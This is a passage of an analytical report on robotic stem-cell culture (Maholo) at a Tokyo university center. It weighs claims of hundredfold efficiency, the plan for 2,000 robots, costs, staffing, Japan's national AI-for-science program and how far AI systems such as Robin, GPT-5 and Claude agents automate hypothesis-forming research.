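| Main complication | Suspected immune reaction | None needing treatment | Membrane on the retina, with swelling |

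The main aim was to shrink the area of damaged RPE, which software measured in photographs taken after an injection of fluorescent dye. The area shrank in all three patients, and none had a serious adverse event. The first patient, a 60-year-old woman, improved her score by almost ten points on a questionnaire about living with poor vision.

Other results for the same patient were less encouraging. Doctors saw signs of a possible immune reaction at 36 weeks, 12 weeks after she stopped taking the drug that suppresses such reactions. The signs cleared up within four weeks of treatment. Her total sensitivity to light at 15 points over the transplant fell from 110 to 66 decibels. Sakai and colleagues attribute this to the immune reaction, although the score was already 66 at 24 weeks, before anyone noticed a reaction.

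The study tested the strips, and it cannot show whether Maholo's medium changes made any difference. The columns cannot show whether the robot or the people did better, because each group is tiny and the first patient, who had the smallest reduction even per strip, also had a different disease. An immune reaction is a known risk when the donor's tissue type does not match the patient's, as was the case for all three.

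Masayo Takahashi now counts ten successful transplants, but that number includes every transplant of iPS-derived RPE cells the group has done since 2014, with the cells in three different forms. The column also reports that vision held steady in every case, but Sakai and colleagues found that the third patient's treated eye got worse on all the visual tests.

In January 2025, the hospital applied to treat 15 more patients with robot-cultured cells under a scheme that lets hospitals offer promising treatments outside normal insurance. *先進医療審査の事前照会事項に対する回答* (2025) contains the reviewers' questions and the hospital's replies. The reviewers doubted that such a wide range of eye diseases belonged in one study, and one thought the quality specifications for the strips were not developed enough. On 21 August, the ministry's committee rated the plan unsuitable, according to *新規申請技術の評価結果* (2025),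 which closed off one route to treating more patients with these cells.

The replies also show why consistency alone is not enough for a medical product. A full sterility test takes about 14 days, so the result arrives after the operation, and the hospital relies on a faster genetic test to catch contamination beforehand. Masayo Takahashi writes that Maholo and AI-based analysis have opened a way to make enough cells for 700 to 800 people in one batch. Such a large batch would make treatment more uniform even without a robot, since hundreds of people would get cells from the same culture. An undetected fault could also reach hundreds of people, so a manufacturer would presumably freeze the cells and finish the slow tests before releasing them.

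### Robots compared with technicians

Other robots offer slightly better comparisons. *Automating iPSC generation to enable autologous photoreceptor cell replacement therapy* describes Cell X, a machine that makes iPS cells from a patient's own tissue and grows them into small pieces of retina. Under the microscope, these looked the same as pieces grown from manually made iPS cells. After 120 days, gene activity in individual cells was also comparable to that in cells produced by hand at a separate laboratory. This is reproducibility in the proper sense, because a different laboratory using a different method got a similar result.

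Sadhu, Schmittlein and colleagues, in *Performance of a Modular Robotic Cluster Matches Skilled Human Operators*, reach a similar conclusion about a group of robots that manufacture cell therapies. Matching a skilled person is an achievement, particularly where skilled people are scarce. But the center's argument depends on robots varying less than people do, and two methods can have the same average result while one varies far more.

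In the experiment still missing for Maholo, several technicians and at least two Maholos at different sites would culture cells from one frozen stock in the same lot of medium, each repeating the work on different days. Someone who did not know which person or robot had grown which cells would score them. The spread between repeats by one robot or person would measure repeatability, and the spread between sites would measure reproducibility. A second lot of cells and medium would show whether the robots kept any advantage when the inputs changed. To judge the cells' quality, the researchers would also need a test they had not used to tune the protocol, such as gene activity.

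The researchers would need about 18 independent runs each from a robot and a technician to have a good chance of detecting that the robot's results had half the standard deviation of the technician's. If each run were a ten-day culture like the one in Kobe, the robot's share would occupy a Maholo for six months, doing one run at a time.

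## The "hundred times" claim and the plan for 2,000 robots

Ten Maholos sharing those 18 runs could finish in 20 days instead of six months. A thousand would still need at least ten days, because each culture takes that long. Adding robots produces more results but doesn't make any one experiment faster. That difference matters in judging Kanda's claim to the business newspaper Nikkei that experiments at the Tokyo center progress about 100 times as efficiently as with humans.

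The center's website gives no measurement to explain the figure. "Efficiently" could refer to how fast a robot moves, how many hours it works, how many cultures are under way at once, or how many results the laboratory gets for its money, and the figure would be very different for each.

### Speed, hours and money

The "hundred times" claim cannot be about speed of movement. Kanda told RIKEN that Maholo has to move slowly when it cultures cells, and it passaged plates only about 1.1 times as fast as people in the 2021 test of the self-scheduling system.

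Running equipment for longer gives a larger gain. Taro Hitosugi, a chemist at the University of Tokyo who also has a post at the Institute of Science Tokyo, made the usual calculation in *大規模集積研究基盤×自動・自律実験* (2025), a set of slides for the education ministry on large shared facilities and autonomous experiments. Laboratory equipment typically runs only during the 40-hour working week, so a machine that ran for all 168 hours of the week would work 4.2 times as long.

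Ten such robots would work 42 times as many hours as one person. To reach 100 times one person's output, each would also have to work about 2.4 times as fast as a person, and Maholo is far slower than that. The comparison is also strange, because ten robots should be compared with ten people, which reduces the gain in hours to 4.2 times.

The cost advantage is harder to judge because the center has not published its costs. As an illustration, suppose a technician costs ¥6 million a year, or about ¥2,900 per working hour. Suppose also that a Maholo robot costs ¥95 million (the reported $890,000 at 2020 exchange rates), lasts ten years and needs an hour of a technician's time every day. The robot would then cost about ¥10.5 million a year, or about ¥1,200 an hour if it worked around the clock. A technician's hour would cost about 2.4 times as much, though repairs and floor space would reduce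 the robot's advantage. For the robot to be a hundred times cheaper, an hour of its work would have to cost ¥29.

| Measure | One robot against one person | Ten robots against one person |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of passaging | 1.1 | 11 |
| Hours available in a week | 4.2 | 42 |
| Hours available, adjusted for speed | 4.7 | 47 |
| Hours worked in the Kobe search | 0.94 | 9.4 |
| Bench hours per yen, with the assumed costs | 2.4 | 2.4 |

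A more generous reading also counts gains from the software. If a robot ran experiments ten times as fast and the software needed only a tenth as many to find a good answer, the search would go 100 times as fast. Keisuke Nagato's *燃料電池生産技術のためのプロセスインフォマティクス* (2026), a poster from the University of Tokyo and its partners about a project on manufacturing fuel cells, lists separate targets of ten times for the speed of experiments and ten times for the speed of the search. It also lists a target of 100 times for searching through ways to mix catalyst ink.

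Kanda may have had something like this in mind, but the Kobe search included no comparison that could confirm it.

Round numbers of this kind are common in the field. In his slides, Hitosugi promises experiments "tens or hundreds" of times as fast, and a diagram looking ahead to 2035 has a scale that goes up to 1,000. His colleagues have built a machine that makes and tests thin films of material without help, and for this he reports a speed-up of more than ten times. *Self-driving laboratories in Japan* (2025), a review of the country's projects, calls for benchmarks, or common tests for comparing such systems. A benchmark for cell culture would have to state what the robot was compared with and when timing started and stopped.

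### Why the cells set the pace

In the Kobe log, the Maholo worked 995 hours, only 22% of the time available. That is less than 38 hours a week, slightly under a full-time job. The robot could do some of that work at night or on a Sunday, which is an advantage when cells need attention at awkward times, but it did not work more hours than a person would have.

A faster robot would have helped very little. Even if the Maholo had done all its work instantly, and the cells had been waiting for it during all of those 995 hours, the five rounds would have taken about 144 days instead of 185, or about 1.3 times as fast. The true gain would have been smaller, because the cells kept growing in some wells while the robot worked on others.

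Getting more results from the robot would require giving it more cultures. Each round had 48, and a technician with eight plates and an incubator could have grown the same number. If the work increased in proportion to the number of cultures, a Maholo running continuously could handle about 214. Ten of them would then produce about 45 times as many results as the Kobe robot did, and it would take 22 or 23 to produce 100 times as many. The first results would still take 40 days.

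This calculation assumes that the jobs never clash. But hundreds of cultures started on the same day would all need passaging on the same day, so somebody would have to stagger them. The robot would also need more incubator space, and people would have to mix 4.5 times as much medium. On the assumptions above, a Maholo that worked only 22% of the time would cost about ¥5,400 per hour of work, nearly twice as much as the technician.

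A hundredfold gain in output would also give people more results to verify and interpret, since "speed is not the same as reliability", as Scientific American put it in its article on the A-Lab.

### From ten robots to 2,000

The university plans to have 20 robots in 2028 and, according to Bernama, around 2,000 by 2040. Parolari still reported the figure of 2,000 at the end of November 2026. Reaching 20 would double the present number in two years. The center would then have to multiply its robots by 100 in 12 years, doubling them about every 1.8 years, or growing their number by 47% a year.

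If growth were that steady, the center would have about 43 robots in 2030, 200 in 2034 and 930 in 2038. More than half of the 2,000 would arrive in the last two years. If the center had fewer than 100 robots in the early 2030s, it could therefore be on schedule, or it might never get much bigger.

The supply of robots could also limit the plan if many of them are to be Maholos. Japan had only 20 Maholos in operation in 2020, and at a constant growth rate the center alone would install more than 600 robots in its final year of growth. It could reach 2,000 much more easily by counting liquid handlers and small single-arm robots, which seems likely because its current ten robots are probably of several kinds. However, a laboratory of 2,000 machines that each do one step would be very different from one where each robot can carry out a whole protocol.

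Even 2,000 Maholos, each growing 214 cultures at a time, would take about 51 years to test all 200 million combinations from the Kobe search once, so people or software would still have to choose which experiments were worth doing.

### Looking after them

More robots also need more human care. There is no published figure for how much each robot in Tokyo needs. If each needed one hour a day, 2,000 robots would require 250 eight-hour shifts every day. Filling those shifts year-round, including weekends and holidays, would take about 400 people, each working 230 days a year.

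The Kobe log, with 22 failed jobs in 185 days, gives a rough idea of how often things would go wrong.

| Year | Robots | Eight-hour shifts of care a day | Failed jobs a day at the Kobe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 2028 | 20 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 2034 (steady growth) | 200 | 25 | 24 |
| 2040 | 2,000 | 250 | 238 |

In 2040 a job would fail about every six minutes, day and night, and more often if the robots were busier than the one in Kobe. Staff can get to know how each of ten robots tends to behave, but 2,000 robots would need a permanent team to deal with failures, including a night shift.

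This problem has already come up with delivery robots. NEDO, a Japanese government agency that funds industrial research, reviewed a project whose team reported that one person could look after ten or more robots. One of the reviewers, Hasegawa of Nagoya University, asked what share of the time the robots were running. With more robots, people have to step in more often, and sooner or later a second robot stops while they are dealing with the first. That lowers utilization, so a claim of ten robots per person means little without a utilization figure.

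A standard queueing calculation shows the effect. Suppose one person is always on duty, each robot runs for an average of 23 hours before it needs help, each problem takes an average of one hour to fix, and both times vary at random. With 10 robots, each would run 94% of the time. With 20, that falls to 88%, and with 30 to 74%, because stopped robots spend most of their time waiting for the person.

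At a large center, a team that shares all the robots can handle a run of bad luck better than one person with 20 robots can, but sharing does not reduce the amount of work. With 20 people on duty in a day, 2,000 robots would each get less than five minutes of staff time.

Other automated laboratories are far from that. According to Hitosugi's slides, the University of Toronto's network of seven self-driving laboratories has five staff scientists per laboratory, 35 in all, including specialists in AI and robotics. The network has only two technicians, and Hitosugi wonders whether that will be enough once everything is running.

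The expansion therefore depends heavily on the self-maintaining laboratory that Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues (2025) proposed, which nobody has yet built. RIKEN aims to have a single room by March 2028, about when the Tokyo center is due to reach 20 robots. If that works, the center could then expand rapidly toward 2,000. Otherwise, it could still buy the robots but would have to hire hundreds of people, despite the shortage of researchers in Japan that prompted the project.

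### Users who never visit

The center's three kinds of access need very different amounts of staff time. Staff plan a fixed-menu service once, and many users can then order it. Each adapted program needs new planning and possibly weeks of trial and error. Users who book time and run the robots themselves take over some of the work, but staff have to train them first.

A center with 2,000 robots would be much easier to run if most of them repeated a few popular protocols. This would suit a biologist who needs a steady supply of retinal cells, but it would make less use of Maholo's versatility and make the center more like a contract manufacturer. The fees are still undecided, and the pilot planned for the fiscal year ending in March 2027 should provide the first evidence of what users want and what they will pay.

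Reports on the center also compare it with CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The comparison fits in some ways. Thousands of physicists share CERN's machines, and most of them work at universities elsewhere and receive data over a network. A biologist at a small university could use the Tokyo robots in the same way.

Physicists share CERN's largest accelerator because it is a single ring, 27 kilometres around, that would not work if it were split up, whereas robots can be divided among many sites. Two hundred universities with ten Maholos each could do as much pipetting as one center with 2,000, and nobody would have to send living cells across the country. The case for a single site therefore depends on other advantages, such as shared staff, expensive microscopes that stay busy, and programs that run on identical machines. CERN is also funded by its member states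 under a treaty, while the Tokyo center is part of one university.

Remote use also requires safety checks. Somebody has to make sure that an order does not involve a dangerous microbe or a harmful gene, and that cells arriving by post are not carrying an infection that could spread to other users' cultures. The center's website does not describe any screening of experiments. A fixed menu gives some protection because it limits what users can order. Programs that users write themselves would need closer checks.

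### The national program

The center's plan fits national policy. On 31 March 2026, the day before the robots went into full operation, the education ministry (MEXT) adopted a five-year strategy for the use of AI in research, *AI for Scienceの推進に向けた基本的な戦略方針* (2026). Like Nakayama, the ministry bases its argument on Japan's shrinking population. It wants to create "at least about three" automated laboratories by the end of the 2030 fiscal year. Researchers from all over the country would send in ideas and get back large amounts of data.

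The ministry's speed targets are more modest than Kanda's figure. Within three years, it wants to have an AI-driven laboratory that could develop new materials ten times as fast. A progress report from May, *「AI for Science の推進に向けた基本的な戦略方針」の推進状況について* (2026), includes a related aim to cut research and development time in important fields to a tenth. According to the strategy, the purpose of the policy is to change how research is organized, not to increase efficiency.

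The first of the three laboratories, a hub called iLIS, will be in Okazaki, in central Japan, rather than in Tokyo. The ministry's call for proposals offered four years of support to one hub. Only national research institutes and university centers that already had a mandate to serve outside users could lead it, though others could join as partners. The National Institutes of Natural Sciences (NINS) and its partners made the ministry's choice public in June in the press release *国内最大級のスマートクラウドラボ「iLIS」を岡崎に整備* (2026).

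The Robotics Innovation Center is one of the partners. Nakayama says in the release that Japan must automate research with AI and robots to return to the top level of world science. The release does not give the center's share of the money or describe what its robots will do for the hub.

iLIS is a different kind of laboratory from the one the university imagines for 2040. A core facility will have machines for chemical synthesis and liquid handling. A network will connect it to large instruments at other institutes, including MRI scanners and electron microscopes, and users will order work through a portal built by the electronics company NEC. Construction runs until March 2028, and regular service begins the following month. The partners aim for 300 outside users a year and a cumulative 300 projects and 150 papers. They also want instruments from different makers to use common standards,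 so that the laboratory does not depend on one supplier. That could make it easier to move a protocol between sites that do not all own the same robot.

According to the release, the rules for using iLIS, including who owns the data, will follow. The release does not describe how the portal would screen requests for safety. The ministry's strategy has a data checklist, with questions about who is responsible and who has access, but it protects confidential information and would not stop a hazardous experiment.

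Shinshu University, in Nagano, is instead planning a consortium around a robot laboratory that already works. It described the plans in a press release on 15 June, the same day as the iLIS announcement. The laboratory develops inorganic materials, and its robots and software are meant to plan experiments, make and test samples, and analyze the data. Twelve companies were considering joining through joint research contracts, and the university invited them and others to Matsumoto on 2 July to see the robots.

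Shinshu starts with a narrower field and companies that already have a use for the results. Its materials also don't have to grow for 40 days, so a robot that works at night can save much more time than with stem cells.

### What it might cost

The Tokyo expansion does not appear to have a public budget. The nearest guide is iLIS, which will cost about ¥9.5 billion over four years. The 2026 budget provides ¥4.36 billion of this, matching the sum the ministry had already set aside in its call (¥4.2 billion from a supplementary budget and ¥160 million from the regular one). More than half of the total therefore depends on later budgets. The ministry has larger programs for AI in science, and MEXT (2026) lists two, at ¥32 billion and ¥5 billion, in its plan for carrying out the strategy. These mainly fund research projects, not robots at one university.

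The price of 2,000 robots depends almost entirely on what counts as a robot. Hitosugi's slides list small industrial arms at ¥500,000 to ¥2 million each, so 2,000 would cost ¥1 billion to ¥4 billion, without tools, instruments or programming. At ¥95 million each, 2,000 Maholos would cost ¥190 billion, or 20 times the whole iLIS budget. A bulk order should be cheaper, and prices may fall a long way by 2040. But robots also wear out, and if they lasted ten years, the center would have to replace 200 every year to stay at 2,000.

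The building would be another large expense. iLIS has about 11,600 square metres, and if 2,000 robots filled all of it, each would have less than six square metres, including room for its incubator and the people who restock it. The University of Liverpool's Materials Innovation Factory, which is about the same size, needed an initial investment of £120 million, according to Hitosugi. Unilever paid two-thirds of the construction costs and has its own space in the building, and the government paid the rest. The Tokyo center has not announced a partner on that scale.

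Public criticism of the cost is scarce, perhaps because no price is available. Hitosugi strongly supports automation, but the slides contain several warnings that apply to Tokyo. Large, expensive systems are often officially shared, but only a few people can really use them. Japan lacks people who can work out whether an automated system will repay its cost. The best experiments to automate have few steps, a clear manual and methods that will not soon be out of date. Hitosugi suggests first automating a single step that wastes many people's time, while people do the rest by hand until the next step is ready.

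Turning iPS cells into retinal cells doesn't meet some of those criteria because the protocol is long and hard to reproduce. It demonstrates Maholo's abilities well, but routine passaging or medium changes would probably be a better source of work for hundreds of robots.

Hitosugi also argues that a shared facility should support itself, with regular customers from industry, high utilization and business-minded managers. At the costs assumed earlier, 2,000 Maholos would need about ¥21 billion a year in fees or subsidies, excluding medium, plastic plates and repairs.

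## Automating research from hypothesis to verification

A center that needed billions of yen a year in fees or subsidies would also need a steady supply of experiments worth running. The university hopes AI will come up with many of them. According to Bernama, the university wants robots to carry out almost all research tasks by 2040, "from generating hypotheses to experimental verification". Parolari reports that the Living Laboratory, the project Kanda directs, aims to go further and automate everything from the hypothesis to the written paper.

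Other descriptions of the plan are narrower. The Robotics Innovation Center describes its mission as a future in which AI-powered robots "autonomously and reliably perform experimental workflows". *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation*, which Kanda co-wrote, describes full laboratory automation as the seamless execution of experiments that scientists have thought of. A laboratory could fit both descriptions even if people still supplied every hypothesis.

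### From a question to a conclusion

Most biology projects include six steps, though rarely in a tidy order. Research on dry age-related macular degeneration, the disease of the first patient to receive cells that Maholo had fed, is a convenient example.

1. Choosing a question: could a drug slow the disease?
2. Forming a hypothesis: RPE cells normally swallow debris from the light-sensing cells above them, so a drug that makes them swallow more might help.
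3. Designing an experiment: which drugs to try, at what doses, with which untreated cells for comparison.
4. Carrying it out.
5. Interpreting the results: whether the drug made the difference, or something else about the wells.
6. Deciding what to believe: whether the evidence is good enough to publish, to justify a test in animals, or to drop the idea.

The Tokyo robots carry out experiments, with people to set them up and restock them. Nothing published indicates that software at the center does any of the other five steps. The Kobe search automated more of the process because software also chose the recipes, though people had set the goal and the seven settings. That software did not form a hypothesis in the ordinary sense, since it predicted that a recipe would score well without proposing a reason.

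### A scale of autonomy

Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs in chemistry and materials science*, divide self-driving laboratories into four levels:

1. Piecewise: software picks the experiments, but a person passes its choices to the equipment and brings back the results.
2. Semi-closed loop: software and equipment communicate directly, but a person still does part of each round, such as taking a measurement or resetting a machine.
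3. Closed loop: the system runs, measures, analyses and chooses experiments with nobody intervening.
4. Self-motivated: the system also sets its own scientific goals. No laboratory had reached this level when they wrote.

On the published evidence, the Tokyo laboratory does not yet reach even the piecewise level of this scale, which requires software that picks the experiments. Operating without staff in the room does not meet that requirement. The Kobe search fits the semi-closed level because a person had to photograph the plates in every round. The Tokyo center would have a closed loop if it ran a similar search with automated imaging and medium supply.

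The level the 2040 plan requires depends on what "almost all" means. If people still choose the questions, a closed loop with a very good source of hypotheses might be enough, but if the AI chooses them too, the laboratory would have to be self-motivated.

The scale is limited as a way to judge this plan because it ranks laboratories by how closely the software and equipment work together, not by how much of the reasoning the software does. A robot that tunes the recipe for brown cells would therefore rank above an AI that proposes a new treatment for a technician to test.

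### Robot scientists since 2004

Software that forms hypotheses is older than Maholo, whose development Parolari traces to 2007. Ross King and colleagues described their first robot scientist in 2004. Its successor, Adam, appeared in *The Automation of Science* (2009).

Adam started from a model of yeast chemistry that had gaps. Biologists knew that yeast carried out certain reactions, but not which genes encoded the enzymes responsible. For each gap, Adam looked up genes that encode such an enzyme in other species and searched for similar genes in yeast. Each match became a hypothesis that the yeast gene encodes the missing enzyme. To test it, Adam took a yeast strain that lacked the gene, grew it with and without chemicals related to the reaction, and compared its growth with that of normal yeast. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes this way, and King's group later checked some of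 its conclusions by hand.

Seventeen years before the Tokyo center opened, one machine was already forming hypotheses, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. It could do so because yeast growth is easy to measure and the hypotheses all followed one template, of a kind that most medical questions don't fit.

In 2016, Hiroaki Kitano, a systems biologist at Sony, proposed a much bigger goal, an AI that could make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. *AIロボット駆動科学とAGI* (Takahashi, 2026), a set of slides on robot-driven science, gives 2050 as the target date. According to the slides, Japanese, American and British researchers agreed on the challenge at a workshop at the Alan Turing Institute in London in February 2020. It became known as the Nobel Turing Challenge, with "Turing" referring to Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person, because Kitano also wants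 the AI's science to be indistinguishable from that of the best human scientists.

The challenge has close links to the Tokyo center. Takahashi, who led the Kobe project on which Kanda worked, organizes the challenge's workshops with Kitano, King and others. According to the slides, the challenge also influenced the goals of Moonshot, a Japanese government program for ambitious research. The Tokyo deadline is ten years earlier than Kitano's, but the university has not specified how good the discoveries need to be.

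### GPT-5 and 36,000 protein recipes

A large language model is software trained on huge amounts of text to write and reason in ordinary language. Unlike Adam, it can generate hypotheses of many forms. In the best-known case of one directing a physical biology laboratory, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks used GPT-5 in early 2026 to look for cheaper ways to make a protein.

The method, cell-free protein synthesis, makes proteins without living cells. Scientists break cells open, keep the machinery that builds proteins, and add DNA, amino acids, salts and a source of energy. A reaction takes hours and fits in a tiny well. The mixture is hard to get right because it has many ingredients, and the best amount of each depends on the others.

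GPT-5 wrote a batch of recipes, and a program checked that Ginkgo's machines could carry them out. Robots then mixed the reactions and measured how much protein each had made. GPT-5 analysed the data and wrote the next batch. OpenAI's account, *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), reports six rounds and 580 plates. According to Scientific American, the system tried more than 36,000 different reactions and cut the cost of the protein by 40% compared with a published benchmark. By OpenAI's figures, the cost fell from $698 to $422 per gram.

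That is more than 250 times the number of recipes tested in the Kobe search. A Maholo growing 48 cultures every 40 days would take 82 years to test them all.

The result is good evidence that a language model can design experiments, learn from the data and improve on published work. It is weaker evidence about hypotheses, because people chose the goal and success was unusually easy to measure: the protein glows green, and a machine can read its brightness. OpenAI reports results for only one protein, and people still handled reagents and improved the protocol. The 40% figure also does not separate GPT-5's contribution from the robots'. Bayesian optimization might have found an equally cheap recipe with 36,000 attempts.

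Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, thinks the models proved to be competent experimentalists. That seems fair, but Scientific American points out that competent execution is not the same as insight.

### A treatment proposed by AI

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name from the American research organization FutureHouse that automated more of the reasoning but none of the lab work. Given a disease, dry macular degeneration, the system read the literature, proposed making RPE cells swallow more debris, and suggested drugs to test. People did the experiments and gave the data to Robin, which analysed them and suggested what to do next.

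Robin's best candidate was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already used in Japan. It increased swallowing in cultured cells. Robin then proposed measuring gene activity in the treated cells, and found that a gene involved in pumping fats out of the cell had become more active.

According to the paper, nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for this disease. But researchers had already studied drugs of the same class in macular degeneration, so the hypothesis was a modest extension of existing knowledge. An effect in cultured cells also doesn't show that the drug would work in patients. Still, Robin did the steps that are missing in Tokyo, and the work people did by hand was cell culture, which the Tokyo robots already do. Combining Robin with those robots would be a sensible early test of the university's plan.

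| Step | Tokyo center now | Kobe search | GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | People | People | People | People |
| Forming a hypothesis | People | People | AI, within a set goal | AI |
| Designing experiments | People | Software, within seven settings | AI | AI in outline |
| Carrying them out | Robots and people | Robot and people | Robots and people | People |
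| Interpreting results | People | Software and people | AI | AI |
| Deciding what to believe | People | People | People | People |

Some companies claim much larger gains. Scientific American reports that Lila Sciences, a start-up that builds AI for scientific reasoning, says it developed an experimental cancer treatment at about 1% of the cost of the leading effort. Nobody has independently verified that figure.

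### The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme

AI has also searched existing data for discoveries. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists have adapted to edit genes.

Another group then said it had already made the discovery. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times in September that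 it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them.

If Anthropic is right that the agents reached the result independently, the Copenhagen work strengthens the evidence of their ability, because experts had thought the same thing worth pursuing. It would weaken only the claim that the agents were first. If Mestre is right about the steering, people did more to choose the question, and the agents mainly searched quickly. The instructions and logs from those 21 hours would help show who is right.

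A shared robot laboratory could easily have similar disputes. A biologist who discusses an unpublished idea with the center's AI agents will want to know who else can benefit from it, so the terms of use will have to cover confidentiality and credit as well as fees.

### When experts reject the answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do a whole research project. They gave agents two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

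Two questions are a small sample, and newer models may do better. But agents can run AI research experiments on a computer, so a lack of robots or manual skill does not explain the result. The agents struggled to produce work that experts would accept. The study also had judges who already knew the subject well. A laboratory that forms new hypotheses every night would need people or software able to judge each one, and Parolari asks who in Tokyo will do this.

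This matters more as the number of hypotheses grows. Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, and each experiment detects a true hypothesis 80% of the time and wrongly supports a false one 5% of the time. The robots would report about 58 successes, of which only eight would be real.

A better source of hypotheses helps a great deal. If 20% of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, 160 of the 200 successes would be real. Repeating experiments helps too. Retesting the 58 successes from the weaker source would take only 58 more experiments and leave about nine successes, of which six would be real. Robots are well suited to retesting, provided that each retest uses fresh cells and medium.

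### Whether experiments or ideas are scarcer

One argument for building robot laboratories now is that AI's reasoning is improving so fast that physical experiments will soon be the slowest part of research. A computer can check a mathematical proof by itself, but testing a hypothesis about cells requires an experiment that takes as long as the cells need. Anthropic's agents found an enzyme system in under a day, but its function was still unknown in early October.

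If a stem-cell project needs 20 days of reading and analysis for every 40-day culture, an AI that cut the 20 days to almost nothing would make each round 1.5 times as fast. Nearly all the remaining time would be spent growing cells. If the experiment were instead a one-day reaction with the same 20 days of analysis, the AI would make each round about 21 times as fast. Better reasoning therefore speeds up research most when experiments are short, and it makes running many at once more valuable when they are long.

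Kelly takes this side, saying that most of the important work in science is "happening in the world of atoms". Ginkgo sells laboratory automation, so this is also an argument for its products. Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, disagrees, telling Scientific American that "most Nobel Prize–level discoveries are not throughput-limited; they are intelligence-limited", because most Nobel Prizes in biology went to people who connected separate areas of the field. On this view, more experiments may produce a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough.

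Beam also has a commercial interest, but there is some evidence for the point. Recursion, a drug company in Salt Lake City, can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week and has taken several drug candidates into clinical trials. Yet the benefits of this kind of automation are still unproven for most of the drug industry. If throughput were the only constraint, they should be easier to see by now, even allowing for slow trials.

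The two views are compatible if they describe different times. Ideas may be scarcer than experiments today, but that may reverse once AI can easily supply good ideas. A university planning for 2040 could reasonably prepare now for a shortage of experiments, since it takes years to build a laboratory and train its staff.

Better data is another reason to build such a laboratory, according to Brad Ringeisen of the Innovative Genomics Institute. Ringeisen says that 90% of attempts fail, and that researchers can either do far more experiments at the same failure rate or build a more precise model of the disease. The institute has chosen the second approach. Ringeisen worries that researchers short of money will train AI on whatever data already exists, whereas DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold succeeded because it had a large and carefully curated dataset. Robots that log every step,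 including those of failed experiments, could produce data of that quality if somebody decides what is worth measuring.

The opposing view is that research will still depend mainly on people because it requires judgment and hands-on knowledge. LADEC (2026), the program of a Japanese laboratory-automation conference held in July, says that most uses of AI agents in research are still limited to tasks that can be done on a PC, such as reading papers and analysing data. According to its session on organic chemistry, unwritten knowledge plays a decisive role in whether a synthesis works, so installing a robot does not instantly speed up research.

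Even closed loops need some of this knowledge. According to *Self-driving laboratories in Japan*, the thin-film machine that Hitosugi's colleagues built also found a new battery electrolyte. Its software was efficient partly because materials researchers had tuned it using their sense of which settings were workable and how much the results were likely to change.

A lack of hands-on knowledge seems a less permanent obstacle than a lack of judgment. Engineers can add cameras and sensors, and the same review reports that a RIKEN team has used language models to turn written procedures into robot code. But the Tokyo center's immediate shortage may be in planning rather than in ideas or robot hours. Every new experiment still has to be planned separately, and unless the center automates that work, better hypotheses will only add to the experiments waiting to be planned.

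### The researcher's job

Nakayama expects robots to free researchers for "more creative and conceptual scientific activities". Slides for a Science Council of Japan event describe a similar division of labour in two parallel loops. Robots and software repeat experiments in one loop, while researchers in the other set the direction, do work that depends on their senses, and take on new challenges that teach them more about the field.

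The A-Lab in Berkeley already works somewhat like this. According to Scientific American, it runs through rounds of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, while people improve the machines and set the direction of the research. Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the lab, finds that people who get quick answers stay engaged and ask different questions, whereas those who have to wait three months for a result lose interest. Stem-cell researchers in Tokyo may benefit less in this way, since a robot cannot shorten a 40-day culture.

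Kanda has been more willing than Nakayama to imagine research without researchers. In the 2020 interview with RIKEN, Kanda said that people had to make the first decision to start an experiment, after which the AI could decide when the cells were ready for the next one. Asked whether anyone would be needed if AI and robots could also form hypotheses, Kanda replied that possibly nobody would. Kanda gave the example of AlphaGo, a program that first learned the board game Go from human games and then became much stronger by playing against itself. Kanda thought human science, like human Go, might be biased and might show only a narrow part of a bigger picture.

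Two years later, Kanda called it a mistake to see robots and AI as replacements for people. The two remarks are consistent if the earlier one was about a possible future and the later one about present machines.

AI could still escape human habits of thought in biology, but the comparison with Go leaves out how much less practice it would get. A stem-cell culture takes 40 days, while a computer can play a game of Go very quickly. The rules of Go also determine who won, but no rule determines whether the result of a culture matters.

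People would have a smaller but lasting role in the self-maintaining laboratory described in *Automating Care by Self-maintainability for Full Laboratory Automation*. The laboratory would infer a scientist's aim from a broad instruction, but a person would still have to choose that aim.

Training is a more immediate problem. Kanda told RIKEN that probably nobody in the world fully understood both robotics and molecular biology, and that the best solution was a team whose members could communicate clearly. Kanda and colleagues had started monthly meetings, alternating between Tokyo and Osaka, for people to share their difficulties with automation. Kanda also wanted a textbook that recorded what the pioneers had done, since none existed. The Tokyo center now trains users itself, and Kanda expects a new generation of researchers with a different mindset.

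That generation may have less practice at the bench. *Self-driving laboratories in Japan* presents automation partly as a way to preserve expertise, since an ageing country has fewer young people to learn from experienced ones. JST wrote in 2023 that Takahashi's project aimed to turn experts' unwritten skills into data for robots. This could work well for established protocols, but it is less clear that it would preserve the ability to deal with a new cell type, for which there is no expert to record.

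A student who only orders cells from a menu may never learn to notice when they look wrong. But the people who program the robots need that kind of knowledge. Kanda gave the example of knowing that enzymes cannot be left out for long. Having students do a protocol by hand a few times before they run it on a robot would take little effort and would preserve some of the skill.

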